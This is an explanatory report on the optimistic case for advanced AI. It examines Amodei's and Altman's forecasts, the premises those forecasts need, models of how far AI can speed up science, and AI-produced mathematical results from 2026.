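# The optimistic case for advanced AI: curing disease, faster science and the risk of power struggles

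## The optimistic case and the premises it needs

The optimistic case for advanced AI is the argument that AI will probably, or at least could, make human life much better. Its advocates expect AI to end most disease, speed up science, lengthen lives and make the world rich. The best known of them lead AI companies, and several of them also warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The argument is older than those companies. People usually tell it as a story about the coming decades rather than as premises leading to a conclusion, so it is often hard to tell which part a critic is denying.

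### Powerful AI, superintelligence and alignment

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The system he describes can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or with the others. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the definition's significance comes from the number of copies and their speed, because one more brilliant biologist would change fairly little.

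Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers use "superintelligence" and "powerful AI" loosely, and the terms overlap, but a system only slightly better than the best experts could count as powerful AI if there were very many copies of it.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets a higher bar in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He counts the alignment problem as solved only when developers can robustly guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but does so by overriding their longer-term preferences. An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned under the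 first definition but not under Altman's. This report uses the first, narrower definition, so it has to treat misuse by the people in charge as a separate worry.

By December 2026 AI has some of the properties on Amodei's list. Systems work as agents, which means they take actions on a computer to achieve a goal as well as answering questions. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei reports that models write most of the code at major AI companies, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is good enough at hacking to endanger banks and infrastructure. He does not say that powerful AI has arrived, but he considers it likely if scaling laws, the patterns by which models become more capable as developers use more computing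 power, hold for another year or two.

### The optimists and what they stand to gain

In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but Good seems to have changed his mind later. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

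The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity", a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow, in 2045. He expected people to live radically longer along the way. Kurzweil sold books on the subject, co-founded a business selling longevity supplements and later joined Google.

Amodei's essay, the most detailed recent version of the optimistic case, offers guesses about five areas in the five to ten years after powerful AI appears. His confidence declines from the first area to the last. He distances his view from Kurzweil's and rejects the idea that the world would be transformed within days, because experiments and hardware take time however intelligent the experimenter is. He also rejects the opposite view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

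In the first area, biology and health, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks this would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most genetic disease, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expects the same timetable for the second area, neuroscience and mental health. Most mental illness would become curable, though conditions rooted in the structure of the brain may take longer, and ordinary troubles such as anxiety or poor concentration would become treatable too.

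In the third area, economic development, Amodei says he is less sure that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, because economies are full of corruption, weak institutions and people who may not want what AI offers. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He describes economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a dream scenario rather than the default outcome.

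The fourth area is peace and governance, where Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace. Better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". The last area is work and meaning. Amodei thinks people will still find meaning in things an AI could do better, much as they now enjoy games at which others beat them, but he expects the present economic system to stop making sense in the long run. He suggests that universal basic income could be part of a solution, but admits that nobody has a good solution yet.

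Amodei has a large financial interest in the optimistic case. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each of Anthropic's seven cofounders held shares worth about $20 billion on the day after the company's stock market debut in November 2026, having sold about $280 million worth in the offering. All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding, and together they control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. In his 2024 essay, Amodei says he usually talks about risks partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. Because of his financial interest, his belief in the forecast is weak evidence for it, though the interest does not make the forecast wrong. His doubts about democracy and poverty probably deserve more trust than the rest, since they don't help sell the product.

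Altman's essay is shorter and lighter in tone. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and good governance, people can in theory have anything else. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. Altman also expected 2026 to bring systems that could reach novel insights, and this year's mathematical results bear that out. His interest is less direct than Amodei's. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman explained why he has no equity in OpenAI. But he runs the company, which in June filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing (AP, 2026), and its success increases his influence even without equity.

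Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Ten months later he forecast a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with drug discovery perhaps 1,000 times more efficient (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). In August 2026 he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, with more time for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis has a commercial interest in his forecast, because he leads Isomorphic Labs, which needs investors and drug makers to believe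 that AI will transform medicine.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who is optimistic about AI may mean that a very good outcome is possible, that it is likely, that it is worth the risk, or that it is a reason to hurry. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

Much of the evidence in *Machines of Loving Grace* concerns what is possible. Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200 years and that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, so humans are probably not up against a fixed biological limit. The argument is fair, but it is not evidence that anyone will find the human equivalent by 2040. Amodei acknowledges that the essay describes what happens "if everything goes right" and that he does not know whether such a world is realistic.

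To show that the good outcome is likely, an optimist has to say how things could go wrong and how likely that is. In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about those dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate them, but he remains optimistic that people will get through. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is for it not to be. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, so he has a readership and a reputation at stake, though nothing comparable to a founder's shares. Both sides could accept all of Amodei's facts about turtles and rats and still disagree about how likely the good outcome is.

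A high chance of success also doesn't settle whether the attempt is worth the risk. A 90% chance of ending disease may be a terrible bet if the other 10% is human extinction, while a 20% chance may be an excellent one if failure costs only money. The answer depends on what would happen without AI, how bad the failures are, who bears them, and whether those people agreed to the risk. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A good part of his objection seems to be that the companies are risking other people's lives, and someone could share it while thinking that the companies will probably succeed.

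Even if developing advanced AI is worth the risk, it may be better to go more slowly if delay makes the risk smaller. The strongest argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) describes how, on the morning of the company's stock market debut, Amodei spoke of a treatment that came too late to help Amodei's father, and of AI as a way for scientists to reach the next one sooner. In a television interview the same day, which Huamani quotes, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the rest on safety. That speed is below what the company could reach but still 50% faster than before. Hassabis also combines great hopes with caution about pace. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis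 on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) recalls a 2022 interview in which Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." By June 2026, in a conversation hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis expected AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

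### Six premises

Arguments about AI tend to leave steps out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and had two human coders check the chains for thirty speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), optimists and pessimists diverged mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over values. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample. Still, if the quarrel is mainly about forecasts and causes, it helps to have them written down. The optimistic case, in the form in which everyone benefits, needs six:

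1. Capable AI arrives. Developers build something at or near the level of powerful AI, soon enough to matter to people now alive.
2. It does what people intend.
3. Science speeds up. More and better thinking produces discoveries faster, and does not merely pile up ideas that wait for experiments.
4. Discoveries become treatments and goods that work and that regulators allow.
5. These spread widely, to poor countries and poor people as well as rich ones.
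6. No power struggle destroys or captures the gains. A power struggle is a contest for control between states, between groups within a state, or between people and AI systems.

*Machines of Loving Grace* defends only some of the six premises. Amodei assumes the first for the sake of discussion and mostly sets the second aside, writing that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He argues mainly for the third, on the basis that a few discoveries a decade drive most progress in biology and that more talent would multiply them. He gives the fourth and fifth a hopeful but qualified defence. For the sixth, he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, but he does not predict that this will work. Altman's plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, which amounts to securing the second premise and then the fifth and sixth.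 The sixth still worried Altman a year later, when Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* his concern that a small number of people might end up in charge of the technology.

Suppose that each premise has an 80% chance of being true and that the six are independent, so that learning the truth about one tells nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 multiplied by itself six times:

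0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Someone who finds every single step quite likely should, on these assumptions, expect the whole to fail about three times in four. For the conclusion itself to reach 80%, each premise would need about 96%. This is a useful corrective to a story that sounds plausible at every turn.

But this is a poor estimate, mainly because it assumes the premises are independent. If we know only that each premise has an 80% chance, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the world is well governed and a one-in-three chance that it is badly governed. Each premise has a 95% chance of holding in the well-governed world and a 50% chance in the badly governed one. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 50%, nearly double the first figure, because the failures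 cluster in the badly governed world. Some premises do make others more likely to hold. For example, an AI that does what people intend could help design better clinical trials and plan the distribution of vaccines.

Other links between the premises make some of them less probable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that intelligence brings enormous returns in power as well as in science, and that these returns, combined with the speed of progress, create "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". The abilities that make the third premise more probable would then make the sixth less so. Amodei also expects a flood of new drug candidates to overwhelm regulators built for a slower pace, so the fourth premise would be less probable if the third held. Such links can push the figure below 26%.

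The result also depends on how finely one divides the argument. Splitting the fifth premise into "reaches poor people in rich countries" and "reaches poor countries", and giving each 80%, lowers the total to 21%, although nothing about the world has changed. The same problem affects pessimistic arguments. Koçak and colleagues analyse the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control superintelligence permanently as a single chain of eight premises, which at 80% each would give 17%. Separate routes to the same conclusion have the reverse effect. Yann LeCun, who at the time of the interview was chief AI scientist at Meta, a company with a stake in the answer, reaches the view that catastrophic risks are manageable by three parallel routes. If each route had an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was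 sound. Multiplying all the premises together would instead lower the probability of LeCun's conclusion because it had more support. However, only 6% of the conclusions in the study rested on more than one chain.

Finally, the 26% is the chance of getting everything people hope for, and most of those benefits don't need every premise to hold. Patients in rich countries still get their cancer drugs if the fifth premise fails, and today's systems go on helping chemists and programmers if the first does. But if the second or sixth fails, the world could end up much worse off than if powerful AI had never been built, because the AI could pursue something nobody intended, or a small group could use it to rule without needing anyone's consent or labour. The remaining 74% therefore includes outcomes as different as a delayed cure for Alzheimer's and the end of self-government. For the third and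 fourth claims, the relative likelihood of these outcomes matters more than whether the chance of getting everything is 26% or 50%.

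## Why greater intelligence might speed up science

The third premise of the optimistic case is that more and better thinking produces discoveries faster, though the extent varies by task. Amodei adapts a term from economics, the returns to intelligence, for the gain in speed or quality from applying more or better thinking to a task while everything else stays the same. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Research with a nearly unlimited supply of intelligence would run short of some other input, and the forecast depends on what that is and how soon it happens.

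### What limits the returns to intelligence

One of the five limits Amodei lists is the speed of the physical world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and when each experiment builds on the last, the waiting times add up. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same few results to work with. A third is complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

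Human institutions are the fourth limit. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work. Amodei gives the examples of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last limit is physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

He treats only one of these limits, physical law, as absolute. Given time, AI could help design a bigger particle accelerator, a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or a better system of clinical trials. He therefore expects the other limits to be strict at first and loosen later. He thinks AI will probably improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the extra intelligence will run into the same limits.

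Biology suffers badly from the first three. Experiments are slow, measurements are noisy, and the body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one part. Many biologists have doubted that AI can help them much, because it can analyse their data better but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are imagining a tool for data analysis, whereas powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including running experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. This answers the worry about data well, but it does less to address the slowness of experiments, because cells would still take as long to grow.

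### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei once worked on methods for measuring proteins, so he knows these problems at first hand, though he now runs a company that benefits from optimism about solving them. His forecast starts from his own rough guesses that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that together these drive more than half of its progress. Most of these discoveries are techniques for observing living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer.

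He gives several reasons for thinking that more intelligence would multiply such discoveries. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could often have made them years earlier, and CRISPR is his main example. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Many, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

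Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because he thinks experiments and new instruments take a minimum time, and researchers need a minimum number of attempts to learn what they cannot deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both imply an average speed-up of at least a hundredfold. The longer period leaves room for several rounds of slow experiments. His limit applies mainly to how soon results can arrive, and much less to how many can arrive together.

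The tenfold speedup also depends on the rest of biology keeping up. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half, the ordinary accumulation of results, continues at its old pace. A tenfold increase in major discoveries then raises the overall rate of progress by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5, and a century's worth of progress takes about 18 years. Amodei thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. He may be right, but he says little to support this, and whether a century's progress takes 10 years or 18 depends on it.

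### CRISPR and the problem of hindsight

Some of the evidence for high returns to intelligence is ambiguous. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gains money, students and equipment, which would make a second more likely even if the first was lucky. The evidence from small, unpromising projects is also ambiguous, because a list of great discoveries leaves out the projects that failed, and without them nobody can tell whether such projects succeed unusually often.

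The CRISPR example is more specific and so easier to check. Amodei says that scientists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. The 25 years run from 1987, when a Japanese group noticed an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, to 2012. Nautilus' *The Unbearable Weirdness of CRISPR* recounts how Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna led the team that turned the bacterial protein Cas9 into an editing tool that year.

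But in 1987 nobody knew that the sequence had anything to do with immunity. Morange's *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* dates the description of its main features to 2000–2002. In 2005, three articles used computer comparisons to show that these stretches of DNA contain fragments of viruses that attack bacteria. Researchers proposed in 2006 that they were part of an immune system and tested the idea in 2007. So the time between understanding the immune system and using it to edit genes was more like five to seven years.

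Much of the earlier delay came from missing tools. The Spanish microbiologist Francis Mojica, who found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes, started without the sequencing data that later biologists had, according to Technology Networks' *Francis Mojica*. Recognising a fragment of a virus requires a collection of virus sequences to compare it with, so even a superintelligent reader of the 1987 paper would have had very little to match the strange pattern to.

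Other parts of the story support Amodei. Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by* recounts that Mojica worked out what the repeats were for in 2003, but journals rejected the paper several times and it appeared only in 2005. Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins* adds that his laboratory went years without funding, and that senior scientists advised against caring so much about repeats, since many organisms have them and nobody knew what most of them did. The advice was wrong but understandable, because CRISPR looked at the time like one unexplained oddity among many.

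Here, having many AI researchers would help more than having brilliant ones. A thousand copies of an AI could each follow up a different odd result, so nobody would have to guess in advance which one mattered. They would still need laboratories to test their ideas. The CRISPR story is decent evidence that more researchers, and less prejudice about what is worth studying, could have saved several years, though it only weakly supports a saving of 25 years.

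### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even if more thinking would have sped up past discoveries, future discoveries may need much more thinking. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in several industries and found that effort was rising steeply while progress per researcher was falling. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculate that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

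Suppose biology follows the same pattern. After another 50 years' worth of progress, maintaining today's pace would take about 14 times today's research effort (2^(50/13)), and going ten times faster would take about 140 times. After 100 years' worth, a tenfold pace would take about 2,000 times today's effort. AI could perhaps supply that much thinking, since a million copies working at 50 times human speed do the work of 50 million people, but providing 2,000 times as many microscopes, mice and patients seems much harder.

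These figures depend on what counts as an idea, which is the main complaint in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold on the same data. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switched from percentages to years of life saved, and their critics show that a third measure would turn the decline into a slight improvement. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Amodei's forecast has the same problem, because there is no agreed unit for a year's worth of biological progress.

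A newer study avoids some of this difficulty by counting patents. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to all US private-sector firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. At the start, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.6% more patents; by the end, it tended to get about 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to have faster productivity growth, but the part of growth that patents did not explain declined. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues point out, and might not cover the ones that matter most for growth. But Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also found rising returns to research in US manufacturing without relying on patents, though they conclude that the results of research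 now become obsolete faster.

The case for AI may be stronger if the gloomier finding, from Bloom and colleagues, is right. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that the economy would then need more researchers, which AI can provide, but that if Fort and colleagues are right, ideas were never the main shortage and many more of them might not do much for growth. The group is a think tank that campaigns for a more dynamic economy, and one of Fort's co-authors works there, so it has some interest in Fort's finding being right.

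Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has long argued that the "burden of knowledge" is part of the reason ideas might be getting harder to find. As science grows, each person can master a smaller share of it. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) described a study he wrote with Ryan Hill and colleagues, which found that papers and patents have less impact the further researchers stray from their earlier work. This penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model trained on the literature of every field does not have to specialise in this way, so it might make connections that another thousand human specialists would miss. Jones adds that such models also make plausible mistakes, which are hardest for users to spot outside their own field.

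### The speed limit for a partly accelerated process

However many ideas there are, faster thinking can speed up a project only so much if part of the work isn't thinking. For example, a ten-year project might spend eight years on work that AI can accelerate, such as reading, planning and analysis, and two years waiting for cells and animals. If AI does its part ten times faster, the eight years shrink to 0.8, but the two years of waiting remain. The project then takes 2.8 years, which makes it about 3.6 times faster overall.

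In general, if AI accelerates a share p of the original time by a factor s, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, p is 0.8 and s is 10, which gives a speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 5 here. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 0.8 years, because the project would still include two years of waiting.

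For the whole project to go ten times faster, the fixed part must take less than 10% of the original time, and the rest must speed up by more than a factor of ten. If 5% is fixed, the other 95% must go 19 times faster. A hundredfold gain would need the fixed part to be under 1%, which would be possible in very few projects with living animals.

But AI may also be able to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Amodei expects it to choose experiments better and learn more from each round, so fewer rounds are needed. If that cut the two years of waiting to one, the project would take 1.8 years, which is 5.6 times faster than before. With infinitely fast thinking but no change to the experiments, it would still take two years.

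### Running projects in parallel

The formula describes how long one project takes, but a field can also run more projects at once. Suppose a field always has 1,000 of these ten-year projects under way and finishes 100 a year. If AI shortens each project to 2.8 years, the field finishes about 357 a year. If it also runs 2,800 at once, it finishes 1,000 a year, ten times the original output, although each project is only 3.6 times faster. Amodei's forecast can therefore be compatible with slow experiments.

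Each project still needs two years of laboratory time, so finishing 1,000 a year instead of 100 takes ten times as much laboratory space, equipment and animals. Better experiments could reduce these requirements. Otherwise, running projects in parallel replaces a shortage of time with a shortage of money and equipment, which is easier to fix but takes more than thinking.

Parallel work also doesn't help when one project needs the result of another. A chain of five ten-year projects used to take 50 years. At 2.8 years each it takes 14, and with infinitely fast thinking it still takes ten. So 50 years of progress can fit into five to ten only if little of it comes from long chains, or if AI greatly shortens the experiments. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on his belief that most major discoveries are independent, and his own list contains an exception, since understanding CRISPR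 relied on genome sequencing.

### Jones on bottlenecks in research

Amodei suggested that people study the returns to intelligence, and Jones (2025) took up the suggestion with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest, which Jones calls the strength of bottlenecks.

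The model combines the output of all the tasks into a kind of average. Jones thinks research is closer to a harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate, than to an ordinary average, in which excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If half of the tasks stay at a productivity of 1 and the other half become infinitely productive, the result is 2/(1 + 0) = 2. Overall productivity only doubles, because the unimproved tasks are a bottleneck.

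His model also lets a laboratory move money between tasks, so its results differ from those of Amdahl's law. About a third of research spending goes on things other than people's labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, those tasks would stop holding back the rest, and research would be 1.5 times as fast. Spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would multiply the speed by 1.5 again, making research 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need buildings, materials or microscopes, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

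Much larger gains require AI to take over work that human researchers do. Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. If they took over a quarter of the remaining human tasks and became infinitely good at everything they did, progress could be at most four times faster. If they took over 90% of those tasks, it could be at most 225 times faster. Even an infinitely productive AI would have to take over roughly half of the human tasks to speed up progress tenfold. If it took over 80%, machines would need to become only about ten times more productive to achieve the same gain. Amodei's forecast therefore depends more on how much of researchers' work AI can do than on how far it surpasses a Nobel Prize winner.

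To estimate how strong bottlenecks are in reality, Jones relies on an earlier study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which looked at hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the typical one behaves roughly like a harmonic mean. But the study compared different combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that statistical software does in moments what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced at anything like that rate. This is a fair warning about tools that do one thing well, but it is a weaker argument against powerful AI, which by definition could do most of an economist's other tasks too.

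Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work happens on a computer, and this year's proofs fit this. He expects smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) instead contrasts biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few unexplained results to work from. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) lists three conditions under which AI does best: too many possibilities to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good simulation. Predicting the shape of a protein meets all three, and AlphaFold does in seconds what used to take years of lab work. There is no agreed short-term measure of whether a drug slows human ageing, so researchers have to wait for people to grow old.

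## What AI has contributed to science so far

Jones expected AI to help most where nearly all the work happens on a computer, and the record to December 2026 fits that expectation. AI has produced many important results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and far fewer in biology. Mathematical results are also easier to check. Lean, a programming language for proofs, breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check one by one, so it can confirm a long proof that no person has yet understood. People still have to check that the statement it proves is the one they meant.

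### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. They treat a fluid as continuous rather than as separate molecules. For about 90 years nobody knew whether this treatment could break down, so that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

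OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, proves that blowup can happen. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards while stretching into a long, thin shape. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the blowup, without an infinite outside force. Quantities such as acceleration and pressure become enormous near the singularity, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

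On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set agents running a model still in training to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Staff also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof roughly 88 hours after the first launch, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

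By this account, the agents did the mathematics, while people picked the problems, noticed which one was going well and moved resources to it, as the head of a laboratory would. The rumours also helped, because they made such problems seem within reach.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) across all the problems, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at that price.

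The rumours turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved their version first, but denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. In its announcement, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule this out. Live Science reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

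Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this, and Anthropic and OpenAI are direct competitors. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is right, but it could affect how freely scientists share unpublished ideas with an AI model whose owner might be working on the same problem. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations. Their result is stronger because it needs no outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

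### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem starts with a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n attempts, which is impractical for large n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c greater than zero. If they were right, better algorithms might lower the exponent, but the time needed would still grow exponentially with n. Computer scientists then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

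In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time, leaving aside a much smaller factor, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

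A day later, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a refutation that an internal Claude model had found, also with a Lean proof. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, soon wrote simpler proofs with weaker bounds to make the idea easier to follow. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to work with Ryan Williams to study OpenAI's proof that their own hypothesis is false.

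The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own choice of parameters, that even the better of its two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the method that existing 3-SAT programs use. The result is a large advance in knowledge but does not make computers any faster, so the number of problems solved is a poor measure of the benefits to people outside the field.

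### Hundreds of other problems

On October 6 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts about 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the results held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which means OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700.

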